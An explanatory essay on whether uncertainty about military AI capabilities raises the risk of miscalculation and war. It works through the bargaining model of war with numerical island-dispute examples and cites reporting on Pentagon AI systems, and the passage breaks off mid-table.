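# Uncertainty about AI military capabilities and the risk of miscalculation

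## Military strength, miscalculation and what AI adds to a force

States sometimes go to war because they disagree about who would win, and military AI gives them new things to disagree about. In a hypothetical case, two neighbours dispute an island. One holds it and defends it with swarms of small drones that search for landing ships and dive on them. The AI software that steers the drones has never run against the jammers on the other state's fleet, and it won't unless there is a war. Each state's engineers have had good results on their own test range. If each government trusts its own engineers, the state holding the island sees no need to compromise, and the other sees no reason to hold back its fleet.

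A miscalculation is a decision to fight, threaten or stand firm that rests on a wrong estimate of strength, cost or intent. Governments can miscalculate even when they reason carefully from the data they have, and they can do so without AI. The bargaining model of war, which predates the current wave of military AI, holds that states may fight because they misjudge the balance of strength, even though some peaceful deal would have left both better off. The question here is whether AI makes such errors more common or more damaging.

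### Why a count of weapons is a poor guide

The military balance between two states is how their forces would fare against each other in a particular war. People often estimate it by counting ships, aircraft or missiles, because satellites can photograph them. In the island example, that estimate can be far off because the photographs don't show how well the claimant's jamming works. Suppose the holder has 600 drones, the claimant has 30 landing ships, five hits sink a ship, and every drone that gets past the jamming scores a hit. Sinking the whole fleet then takes 150 drones. If the jamming throws off one drone in five, 480 get through and the landing is hopeless. If it throws off nineteen in twenty, 30 get through and sink six ships, and the other 24 unload their troops.

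Counts of ships and missiles have always left out qualities such as the skill of a crew, so this is partly an old problem. In *The More Dismal Science*, the political scientist Lindsay (2024) argues that military power is not a simple function of its inputs. Gunpowder and aviation each forced armies to rebuild their doctrine and their arms industries. Some states failed to do so, and some that succeeded still lost their wars. Lindsay expects the same of data, computing power and algorithms, the inputs that popular accounts of military AI tend to count.

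The balance also depends on how long a war lasts, since a force can be far ahead in a 38-day war while its advantage in a 180-day war is in real doubt. During the American war with Iran in 2026, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Stanley added that the Pentagon has in the past underestimated how long wars would last, and that it still has work to do on supply chains that could sustain such a pace for months or years.

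Software also makes a force harder to assess, because it can change while everything visible stays the same. In September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to take all of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A foreign analyst who counted American aircraft before and after the move would not have detected it. Even the Pentagon might not have been able to tell quickly whether the force had become stronger or weaker.

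### What militaries use AI for

An AI-enabled force is a military force whose sensing, planning, targeting, cyber operations or weapons depend on AI software. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in comparing AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that improves other equipment but is not itself a weapon. AI therefore cannot be counted the way warheads can.

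In intelligence analysis, AI sorts through more material than people could read or watch. The best-known American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified reports in one display, and its computer-vision models pick out and track possible targets, as Vincent (2026) describes in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, plans to give its analysts similar help with tasks that now take days or weeks, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

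Decision support goes beyond describing a situation and helps a commander choose how to respond. Maven is used for this too, since it speeds up the process from spotting a target to striking it. Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and Stanley credited it with helping US forces reach their 13,000 targets. The 13,000 figure measures pace, but it does not show how many of the targets were the right ones or how many the same forces would have struck without Maven.

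Autonomous weapons use the software in combat itself. Lonergan notes that some drones have already evaded enemy countermeasures on the battlefield and closed in on their targets without a human at the controls. The drones in the island case are weapons of this kind.

In cyber operations, AI can find weaknesses in a network, write code that exploits them, and help defenders fix them. The clearest case from 2026 is a break-in at an unclassified system belonging to the American intelligence agencies, which DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*. A person familiar with the matter said that classified systems were unaffected. The intruders reportedly used ARTEX, an autonomous AI tool for penetration testing (attacking a network to find its weak points), according to Bureau of AI's incident tracker entry *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly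 used in breach of CIA and ODNI*. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, so they may have been a foreign service or ordinary criminals. States are clearly interested in such operations. The CIA made offensive cyber work one of its core functions in a reorganisation, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026).

Logistics gets less attention and may be where AI has the most routine uses. US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, put data scientists on its operations floor during the Iran war. They produced roughly 33 small applications in the first two weeks, Vincent reports. One summarised the past day's movements, including late arrivals, for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours. An enemy planner estimating how fast American forces could reinforce a theatre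 would need to know about tools like this, some of which had not existed a month earlier.

### Whether it works, whether the owner knows, whether the rival believes it

People who debate military AI often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the AI works, whether its owner knows that it works, and whether the rival believes that it works.

Whether a system works depends on the enemy and the conditions as well as the system itself. The holder's drones may find ships reliably over a test range with little interference but lose them in heavy jamming. Even if the drones can overcome the jammers the claimant has in July, they may fail against the ones it installs in September.

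The owner of a military AI system can also misjudge it, by trusting it too much or too little. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes three stages of trust in a new technology. Early on, users trust the technology more than its performance warrants and stop checking its output, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly forces because of false confidence in the software that told friend from foe. Next, often after accidents, comes a "trust gap", in which the technology has improved but its users have not regained their trust in it. About a decade ago, soldiers told survey researchers that they would prefer close air support from a crewed aircraft over a drone, even if the two had identical capabilities. With enough experience,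 users' trust comes to match the technology's performance, which the article calls calibration.

The article presents the cycle as a simplified model and notes that some technologies never went through it (DVD players improved steadily, and expectations rose with them). The cycle makes an owner's word a poor guide to a force's strength, because an overconfident owner and a well-calibrated one would both say that the system works. Some owners do voice doubts. General Randall Reed, who leads Transportation Command, warned in September 2026 that enemies could manipulate algorithms and push American logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence", according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). Inspecting a system cannot always settle such doubts. As Lonergan points out, even the engineers who build generative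 models have trouble reconstructing why a model gave a particular answer, and testing has limits too.

The rival's beliefs depend on the evidence it can see and how it interprets that evidence. Much of the evidence is hidden because firms keep their models and training data private and governments keep the military versions secret. Even routine disclosure can shrink. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that outside experts urged the Pentagon's AI organisation to publish the kind of information the old office used to supply, after the Pentagon renamed the organisation in 2026 and redesigned its website. States often have a sound military reason for secrecy, since a state that shows how its drones find ships helps the enemy hide them. Lindsay concludes that if AI adds to a state's power without reducing uncertainty about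 that power, failed deterrence and miscalculation become more likely.

The island case comes out differently depending on how the three answers combine.

| Do the drones beat the jamming? | What the holder thinks | What the claimant thinks | What may follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | They do | They do not | The claimant attacks and loses its fleet |
| No | They do | They do not | The holder refuses a compromise, then loses the island |
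| No | They do | They do | No attack: the claimant stays away from a defence that would have failed |
| Yes | They may not | They do | The holder gives up something in talks that it could have kept |

Only the first two rows end in war, and in both the two governments disagree. In the third row both are wrong and the peace holds, so peace does not require accurate beliefs. Better information for one side alone could turn the third row into the second, because a claimant that found out its jammers work would have a reason to sail.

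### Strength, resolve and intent

Everything so far concerns capability, which is what a force could do if its government used it. Capability is separate from resolve, which is how much loss a government will accept to get its way, and from intent, which is what it plans to do. The claimant might know exactly how many drones would get through and still not know whether the holder would fight a long war over a small island. The holder, watching ships gather, might know exactly what they can carry without knowing whether they are there for an exercise or an invasion.

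The distinction between strength and resolve matters because the stronger side is often not the more determined one. Lindsay cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a far more advanced military failed to win decisively. North Vietnam could have estimated American firepower perfectly and still have missed what decided the war. Judging a rival's AI more accurately would not correct a misjudgment of its resolve.

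AI can also blur the evidence about resolve. A government that sends soldiers shows that it will accept casualties, but sending drones instead reveals much less about its resolve. As Lindsay observes, the target of a drone campaign cannot tell whether its enemy chose machines because they were most effective or because it was unwilling to lose people. Building a more capable force might therefore make a state look less determined.

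### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Deterrence means discouraging another state from an action, such as an attack, by persuading it that the action would not be worthwhile. The two standard forms are deterrence by denial, which convinces the attacker that an attack would fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens to inflict harm in return, not necessarily on the battlefield. An Atlantic Council analysis quotes John Mearsheimer, who describes punishment as often a threat against an opponent's population and industry, and denial as persuading the opponent that it will not reach its goals on the battlefield. The holder of the island practises denial if it relies on its drones to sink the landing ships. It practises punishment if it instead promises to bombard the claimant's ports or cut off its trade after any landing.

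*Legacies Worth Considering* (Zilincik, 2026) traces current uses of the term "denial" to two traditions, coercion and control, and argues that analysts who ignore the difference end up confused. Coercion influences the enemy's decisions, while control limits what the enemy is physically able to do. Drones that sink the claimant's fleet exercise control, whatever the claimant believed beforehand. Deterring the fleet from sailing is coercion, and it requires the claimant to believe in advance that the drones would work.

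Deterrence is demanding even without AI. Lonergan, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, writes that the deterring state must make a clear and credible threat against something its adversary values, and reassure the adversary that it will not be harmed if it holds back. Each step depends on how the adversary perceives it, and a software update is harder to perceive than a tank brigade on a border.

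### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether AI makes miscalculation more likely comes from several sources, none of which is enough alone. Theory can establish which errors could lead rational governments into war, and on what assumptions, but not how often governments make them. Technical tests measure what a system does under known conditions. They cannot reproduce an enemy who adapts, and they do not measure what leaders believe. Historical cases involve real decisions with known outcomes, but they concern other weapons, and the wars that good judgement prevented are hard to identify. Intelligence records allow a direct comparison between one state's estimate of another's forces and the forces that existed, though they tend to reach the public decades late and in selected pieces. In experiments, chiefly wargames and surveys of officials, researchers can change one fact and hold the rest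 steady, but the participants know that nobody will die. Recent wars are the only source on AI in use against a real enemy. However, most of the figures come from the armies and companies involved, and performance against a weaker opponent is an uncertain guide to performance against an equal one. On the gravest case, AI in nuclear forces, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* states that the evidence for an empirical judgement does not yet exist.

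## How hidden strength can lead to war in the bargaining model

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". The island dispute seems to support this. But if both governments expect to win, at least one of them is wrong, and they would lose ships and crews finding out which. They could avoid those losses by agreeing now on roughly what the war would have given each of them.

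In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treats the central puzzle about war as why states fight when fighting destroys things that both sides value. Whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to accept them beforehand. Showing that a government thought the prize was worth a war doesn't solve the puzzle, because the government would have liked the prize even more without one. The lack of a world government to stop states from fighting explains why they can fight, but not why they choose such a wasteful way to settle a dispute.

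### The bargaining range

Call the state that holds the island A and the state that claims it B. The prize is the island with its fishing grounds and seabed, and its total value is 1. A peaceful deal gives A a share x and B the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the prize. (The same losses at sea therefore count as a higher cost if the island matters less.)

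On average, war gives A p − cA, so A prefers any deal in which its share, x, is larger than that. War gives B 1 − p − cB, so B prefers any deal that leaves it more than that, which means any x smaller than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − cA and p + cB to war, and these deals make up the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the two states' combined costs of fighting. Since both costs are positive, the range always exists, even if one side is far stronger.

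Fearon illustrates this with two players who can either split $100 or pay $20 each for an even chance at all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

The result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the states can divide the prize. The last assumption looks the weakest. France and Prussia, for instance, went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and a throne is hard to share. Fearon replies that states can usually make up the difference with money or with concessions on something else. For example, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. When leaders can't make such deals, Fearon suspects that the obstacle is usually domestic politics rather than the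 thing in dispute.

If a deal always exists, an explanation of war has to show why the two sides fail to reach it. Fearon finds two convincing reasons. The first is the commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. The second starts from private information, meaning something one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other side does not.

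### When only A knows whether its AI works

Suppose A's engineers have secretly obtained one of B's jammers and tested their drones against it, so A knows whether its AI works. A would win a war with probability 0.7 if the AI works and 0.4 if it doesn't. B knows these two figures but not the test result. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. B makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer of a share that A may keep, and sends its fleet if A refuses.

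If the AI works, A expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war and will refuse anything less. If the AI fails, A expects only 0.3 and will settle for that. B therefore has two offers worth considering:

- It can offer 0.6, which A accepts either way. B keeps 0.4.
- It can offer 0.3. If the AI fails, A accepts and B keeps 0.7. If the AI works, A refuses, and B gets a war worth 1 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.2.

Let q be the probability B assigns to the AI working. The low offer is then worth 0.7(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.7 − 0.5q, to B. That is more than the safe 0.4 whenever q is below 0.6. If B thinks the odds are even, the low offer is worth 0.45, so B makes it despite expecting a 50% chance of war. B has reasoned correctly and is accepting a risk of war in return for the chance of better terms. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off.

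Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, give the general formula for the cutoff. Writing pH for A's chance of winning if it is strong and pL for its chance if it is weak, B gambles when q is below

(pH − pL) / (pH − pL + cA + cB).

If the AI fails, B saves pH − pL by making the low offer, here 0.3. If the AI works, the low offer leads to war and B loses cA + cB, here 0.2, because it gets 0.2 from the war instead of the 0.4 it would have kept with the safe offer. The cutoff is therefore 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.

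| A's chance of winning if the AI works | A's chance if it fails | Cost of war to each side | B gambles if q is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.43 |

If the AI makes less difference to the outcome of a war, B has less to gain from a low offer and more often makes a higher, safer one. B risks the low offer more often when war would do little damage, because a refusal would then hurt it less.

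Below the cutoff, war breaks out exactly when the AI works, so if B's estimates are accurate, the risk of war across many such crises equals q. The risk rises to 0.6 and then drops to zero, because B switches to the safe offer. A government that takes its rival's AI somewhat seriously can therefore be in more danger of war than one that has good reason to dismiss it. Above the cutoff, B avoids war by giving up 0.6, even when A's drones would have failed.

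### When the two governments believe different things

Suppose instead that there is no secret test and the two governments simply disagree. A is convinced that it would win with probability 0.7, while B is convinced that A's chance is 0.4. Neither changes its mind on learning what the other thinks.

A demands at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, but B will let A keep at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. No share satisfies both, so every offer fails, even those made in good faith. The true bargaining range still exists, but neither government knows where it is.

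This is a case of mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. A gives itself 0.7 and B gives itself 0.6, for a total of 1.3. A deal is still possible when mutual optimism is small, because each side will concede something to avoid the costs of war. Suppose war costs each side 0.1. If A gave itself 0.6 and B put A's chance at 0.45, A would demand at least 0.5 and B would concede up to 0.55. With these costs, the two sides' estimates of their own chances have to add up to more than 1.2 before the bargaining range disappears.

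Fearon considers three explanations for how two sensible governments could end up in this position. Emotion may distort their estimates, as Blainey himself believed when he attributed the optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". Analysts with identical information may also reach different conclusions because war is complicated. Finally, each government may know things that the other doesn't. Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, accepts only this private information as a fully rational explanation, reasoning that perfectly rational people with the same information would reach the same estimate. This standard is very strict, and Fearon finds it entirely plausible that real analysts differ because the problem is hard, but he classes this as bounded rationality.

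### When neither side knows

In the original island dispute, neither government knew whether A's drones would work against B's jammers. Suppose both think the odds are even. A's overall chance of winning is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, and both governments know it. A will accept 0.45 or more, and B will concede up to 0.65. If B makes the only offer, it offers 0.45, and A takes it.

This is shared ignorance, meaning that a capability's owner and its rival are equally uncertain about it. The drones, the jammers and B's even odds are the same as in the secret test, but there is no war, whereas in the secret test B makes the low offer and war follows half the time. In this model, uncertainty about a weapon causes war only if the two sides are uncertain to different degrees or in different directions.

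As in the earlier table of outcomes, better information for one side alone can lead to war. When A runs its secret test, the risk of war rises from zero to one half. If B saw the result too, the risk would fall back to zero. A and B would settle between 0.6 and 0.8 if the AI had worked, or between 0.3 and 0.5 if it had failed.

### Why A can't just tell B

After the secret test, A could announce the result. If B believed a report of success, it would offer 0.6 and there would be no war.

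But A would make the same announcement if the test had failed, because a weak A gets 0.6 if B believes it is strong and only 0.3 if it is honest. B can work this out, so it ignores the announcement and makes the offer it would have made anyway. Fearon proves more generally that if A loses nothing by making an announcement, and B doesn't choose its offers at random, then B's offer and the risk of war are the same whatever A says. To change B's mind, A would need a costly signal, an act that a weak or bluffing state would lose too much by imitating.

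When its AI does work, A also has the usual military reason to keep it secret. Evidence good enough to convince B might help B change its jammers, and A's chance of winning would no longer be 0.7. So a state can have reasons both to exaggerate its strength and to hide it, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing.

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders and most European observers thought Russia would almost certainly win. At the council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to nearly 150%. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region. It also knew far more than Russia did about the Japanese army, which had been through a decade of reform and had little combat record for others to judge. Japan was willing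 to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions because it didn't expect a weaker state to attack.

Japan had no good way to correct this. The Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese claim to have a good army, and explaining in detail how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win. The case fits the theory well, but it is a single case that Fearon chose as an illustration. Fearon also concedes that nobody had yet fully worked out the logic of hiding strength, as opposed to exaggerating it.

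Resolve raises the same problem. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon uses such cases to correct Blainey, arguing that war can start even when two sides fully agree about their relative strength.

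In the island example, suppose both governments put A's chance of winning at 0.55, but B doesn't know whether a war would cost A 0.05 or 0.35. A determined A, with the lower cost, would hold out for 0.5, while a reluctant A, with the higher cost, would settle for 0.2. If B's own cost is still 0.1 and it thinks the chance that A is determined is below two thirds, its best choice is to offer 0.2 and risk a war.

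### Can two rational states both be optimistic?

If A is ready to fight, it presumably has good reasons, so a rational B should lower its estimate of its own chances of winning. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that once both sides reason like this, mutual optimism can't lead rational states into war.

They explain the idea with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can then agree to bet on who rolled higher. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each pays a small fee for playing. If either declines, nothing happens. Suppose both plan to bet only on a high roll of 4, 5 or 6. Then Alice should not bet on a 4, because if Bob is willing to bet, she can at best tie and lose the fee. Bob reasons the same way, so both would bet only on a 5 or 6, which rules out betting on a 5 too. That leaves only the 6, and two players who both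 hold a 6 would tie and lose the fee. So nobody bets, whatever they roll.

The general proof has the same structure. For both sides to choose war, each one's chance of winning, averaged over all the situations in which war occurs, must be at least as large as its share in a settlement plus its cost of fighting. The two sides' chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their settlement shares, so 1 would have to be at least 1 plus the total costs of war, which is impossible. The result holds even for leaders who ignore some kinds of bad news. It can fail if the two sides start from different prior beliefs, meaning that their estimates would differ even if they had the same information.

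The proof also assumes that war happens only if both sides choose it, and that either side can always have a settlement instead, on terms that don't depend on how it behaved in the crisis.

Slantchev and Tarar object that the second assumption rules out war by construction. In one of their examples, each side has an even chance of winning and war costs each of them a quarter of the prize, so fighting is worth 1/4 to each. Suppose the proposed settlement gives one side 4/5 and the other 1/5. The side with 1/5 would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules it can't, because its opponent chooses to negotiate. The result is peace, even though both sides have complete information and one prefers war. In a real crisis, a state that wants to avoid war has to offer its opponent something at least as good as fighting.

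The dice game also differs from a crisis. Alice can decline a bet without losing anything, and if she has rolled a 6 she wants Bob to think she hasn't. In a crisis, a strong state wants its rival to know it is strong so that the rival will make concessions, and a weak state wants to appear strong for the same reason. Readiness to fight is therefore much weaker evidence of strength than readiness to bet.

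Slantchev and Tarar present the take-it-or-leave-it model as a proper account of mutual optimism. In the island version, they would call A optimistic if its AI works and B optimistic if q is below the cutoff of 0.6. War then occurs if and only if both are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay anticipated this argument. When A turns down 0.3, B learns that the AI works. B now expects only 0.2 from war, so it would gladly call A and offer 0.6, keeping 0.4 for itself. War follows only because the model doesn't let B make that call, and by then B is no longer optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this objection depends on having only two levels of strength. With three, a refusal rules out only the weakest, and B may still be optimistic enough to offer too little a second time. They add that if a phone call could always prevent an attack, a state satisfied with the status quo could keep calling forever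 and never concede anything.

In their reply, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) make a fair complaint about definitions. If B counts as optimistic whenever it is hopeful enough to gamble, war goes with optimism by definition. They instead say that mutual optimism exists when the two sides' own estimates leave no deal that both would accept. They also insist that both sides must have private information, and they show that if either side can start a war, wars will sometimes happen without mutual optimism. They compare this to an office shared by two students, either of whom can switch on the light. The light is sometimes on when both are there, but also when only one is, so the presence of both can't explain why it is on.

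Whether the secret-test case involves mutual optimism depends on the definition. If q is 0.5, B thinks A's chance of winning is 0.55 and would concede up to 0.65 if it had to. An A with working AI wants 0.6. Some deals are therefore acceptable to both, so by Fey and Ramsay's definition there is no mutual optimism. War still happens because B holds out for better terms. With these numbers, B gambles whenever q is below 0.6, but the range of deals both would accept is empty only when q is below one third.

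Neither camp denies that hidden strength can lead to war. Fey and Ramsay state that incomplete information may still be an important part of the explanation. Their result does challenge the explanation that the two governments simply believe different things. If both were fully rational and began from the same prior beliefs, each would treat the other's confidence as evidence, and the disagreement would shrink. But it is unclear where shared prior beliefs about an untried weapon would come from. Two governments with the same long record of artillery battles might well start from similar estimates of what guns can do, but they have much less reason to start from similar estimates of a weapon with no record.

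*Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs 2020) defends mutual optimism as a rational explanation of war, arguing that an enemy's motives are hard to infer. This weakens the chain of reasoning in the dice game, because Bob's willingness to bet reveals less about his roll if he might be betting because he thinks Alice has already committed them both to play.

### What the theory can't predict

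*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) accepts Fearon's account and argues that, because governments adjust their offers to everything they know about each other, whether a crisis becomes a war must depend on facts that at least one government doesn't know. Outside researchers usually don't know these facts either. Gartzke compares a government to an archer who corrects for the wind as well as possible but still can't hit the same spot with every arrow.

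In the secret-test case with q at 0.5, B always makes the low offer, so whether there is a war depends entirely on the result of a test that B hasn't seen. An analyst with all of B's files could tell that the crisis was dangerous, but would have only a 50% chance of guessing whether it would end in war. An analyst who later obtained A's files too could work out the outcome. Gartzke would still hesitate to call that an explanation, since B makes the same offer whatever the test result.

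Gartzke thinks researchers can still identify the many pairs of states that have neither the means nor the motive to fight, and that they may become good at predicting crises. They can also study whether wars are rarer where states have better ways to communicate credibly. The argument most undermines studies of single wars, which Gartzke compares to trying to explain why a tossed coin came up heads.

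Gartzke's argument is persuasive about individual crises, but researchers can still study the overall odds of war. The cutoff in the secret-test case depends on the cost of war and on how much difference the AI makes, and outside researchers can sometimes estimate both. Testing whether AI makes wars over hidden strength more common would require experiments or comparisons of many crises. A single war between two AI-enabled forces, or a single crisis that ended peacefully, would prove little about the general risk.

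## What AI changes in the bargaining model

The bargaining model applies to any weapon whose strength governments might misjudge. The argument that AI in particular raises the risk of war adds four premises:

1. AI makes the military balance more uncertain.
2. The uncertainty is lopsided, meaning that one side knows more than the other or that the two believe different things.
3. Neither side can credibly clear it up.
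4. The disagreement that remains is larger than the costs of war.

Each premise is plausible for some military uses of AI and doubtful for others.

### Is the balance harder to judge?

Lindsay lists four parts of the simplest bargaining model that AI could change: each side's power, the costs of war, what each side demands, and uncertainty about any of these. A gain in one side's power doesn't by itself make war more likely. Suppose AI raises country A's chance of winning a war against country B from 0.55 to 0.7, both governments know it, and war would cost each side 0.1 of the value of what they are disputing. Before the change, both sides preferred a deal to war if it gave A a share between 0.45 and 0.65. Now that range is 0.6 to 0.8. B has to concede more, but the two can still settle. Lindsay expects that when both sides can see the gain, war becomes less likely and successful threats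 become more likely.

However, gains from AI are often hard to see. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that current tests of AI's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. Hidden cyberattacks add to the uncertainty, because a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its systems.

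Misjudging an AI system matters more when the system would do more to decide the war. B could be wrong about the outcome if it misjudges the drones that defend the island, but misjudging an app that summarises A's cargo movements would barely change its estimate of A's chances. The premise therefore looks sound for autonomous weapons and cyber operations, and weaker for much of the routine software that militaries have adopted.

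### Is the uncertainty lopsided?

If A and B are equally unsure whether the drones work, they can still settle. Fearon applies a similar idea to cyber operations in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from RAND and Perry World House. If AI helps each side break into the other's networks, commanders can't be sure that their own systems will work when needed. Fearon suggests that when this doubt is roughly equal on both sides, it could be "a mild force for peace", because starting any complex operation becomes riskier. But a state that could remove every intrusion from its own networks while disabling its enemy's would have a large advantage, and its enemy might not know about it.

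Equal ignorance may not last, though, because states can deliberately create private information. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, model two states that start with no private information. Each invests in its military before they bargain, and they go to war if bargaining fails. Across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

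A simplified version of the island case shows how this can happen. Suppose A can secretly spend 0.1 on work that makes its drones beat the jamming. A would win a war with probability 0.7 if it does the work and 0.4 if it doesn't, and B makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If B were sure that A had done the work, it would offer 0.6, and A would have done better to save the 0.1. If B were sure that A hadn't, it would offer 0.3, and A would do better to spend the 0.1 and fight for 0.6.

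In the only stable outcome, both sides choose at random. A does the work with probability 0.6, which makes B's two offers equally good for B. B makes the high offer, 0.6, two-thirds of the time, which makes doing the work and skipping it equally good for A. War breaks out when A has done the work and B makes the low offer, which happens 20% of the time (0.6 × 1/3). If B could watch A's engineers, A would do the work, B would offer 0.6, and there would be no war.

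Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger. Their result isn't about AI, but it probably matters more for software than for ships, because software is easier to improve in secret. The result assumes that A knows what its money has bought. If A's own tests are poor, A may know little more about its own strength than B does.

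### Can either side clear it up?

As in the secret-test case, B has no reason to believe A if A merely announces that its drones work, and proof might help B counter them. Lindsay notes that many plans for military AI have this problem because they depend on speed, stealth and surprise. Cyber operations are the clearest example, since they rely on hidden weaknesses that the enemy would fix if it knew about them.

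This is less of a problem for AI whose value doesn't depend on surprise. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps suggests that states could verify one another's AI development by tracking computing power and energy use and by auditing hardware. B could learn from such evidence how much AI A can build, but not whether A's drones can find ships through heavy jamming. Kreps also concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it is open about its AI development while its rival stays secretive.

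### Is the disagreement larger than the costs of war?

If each side's losses from war equal 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute, two governments that simply disagree about their chances of winning can still settle unless their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.2. If drones replaced crews and cut those losses to 0.03 each, the limit would fall to 1.06, so a smaller disagreement could prevent a settlement.

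AI won't necessarily reduce the losses from war, because drones that keep one side's crews out of danger can also destroy more of the other side's forces. Lindsay points to Ukraine, where both armies have used drones in a long war of attrition.

The premise is also stricter than necessary. When A has a secret, B may gamble on a low offer even though some deals are acceptable to both. Suppose working AI raises A's chance of winning by only 0.05 and the two sides' combined costs are 0.2. By the formula from the secret-test case, B still gambles if it thinks the chance that the AI works is below 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. Uncertainty well below the combined costs can therefore still create a small risk of war.

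AI can also change what states demand. If chips, data and skilled people make a military stronger, Lindsay expects states to compete over them, and the chipmaker TSMC might make Taiwan more important to the United States. Costs in the model are relative to the prize's value, so doubling that value reduces a cost of 0.1 to 0.05 and halves the bargaining range.

Using machines may make a government look unwilling to bear losses, as Lindsay argues, which can change what its rival offers. In the earlier example about resolve, B risked a war if it put the chance that A was determined below two thirds. Suppose B puts that chance at 0.8 while A's marines guard the island, and at 0.5 after A replaces them with drones. B then switches from a safe offer to one that risks war. This may be a mistake, because A has less reason to avoid a fight if it would lose only machines.

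Lindsay adds that an enemy facing robots may attack civilians instead, to impose losses that hurt, and cites research finding that militants in Pakistan carried out more terrorist attacks on civilians after coming under drone attack.

Even if all four premises hold, war is only a risk. As Gartzke observes, if uncertainty always led to war, the states involved would know that war was coming and would no longer be uncertain. Many crises between AI-enabled forces could satisfy all four premises and still end peacefully.

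### When one side expects to fall behind

In the model so far, the military balance stays fixed while the two sides bargain. AI can change that balance within months, which creates a commitment problem, Fearon's other main explanation of war. If A is about to grow stronger, B can't rely on A to keep a settlement, and this can lead to war even if both sides have accurate information.

Suppose the island yields 1 a year and both governments care about the next five years. This year B would win a war with probability 0.6. Next year A will install new AI, and B's chance will fall to 0.2. War costs each side 0.5 whenever it happens, and the winner gets the island's full yield from then on.

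If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.5 = 2.5. If it waits, A can give it the whole of this year's yield, worth 1. But from next year A could expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.7 from a war over the remaining 4, so A will leave B at most 1.3 of that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 1.3 = 2.3 to B, so B attacks now.

Both sides would prefer some other deals to war now. For example, B could take all of this year's yield and 40% of the yield after that. B would get 2.6 and A would get 2.4, compared with only 1.5 for A if they fought now. But once A has its new AI, it can get 2.7 by fighting, so it has no reason to keep the deal. B can foresee this, so it can't rely on A's promise.

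B's estimates are correct here, so its attack isn't a miscalculation. Miscalculation can occur when B is unsure whether the new AI will work. Suppose it works with probability r, and both sides learn next year whether it does. If the AI fails, B's chance of winning stays at 0.6 and A will concede up to 2.9 of the later yield.

| B's choice | The most B can expect |
| --- | --- |
| Attack now | 2.5 |
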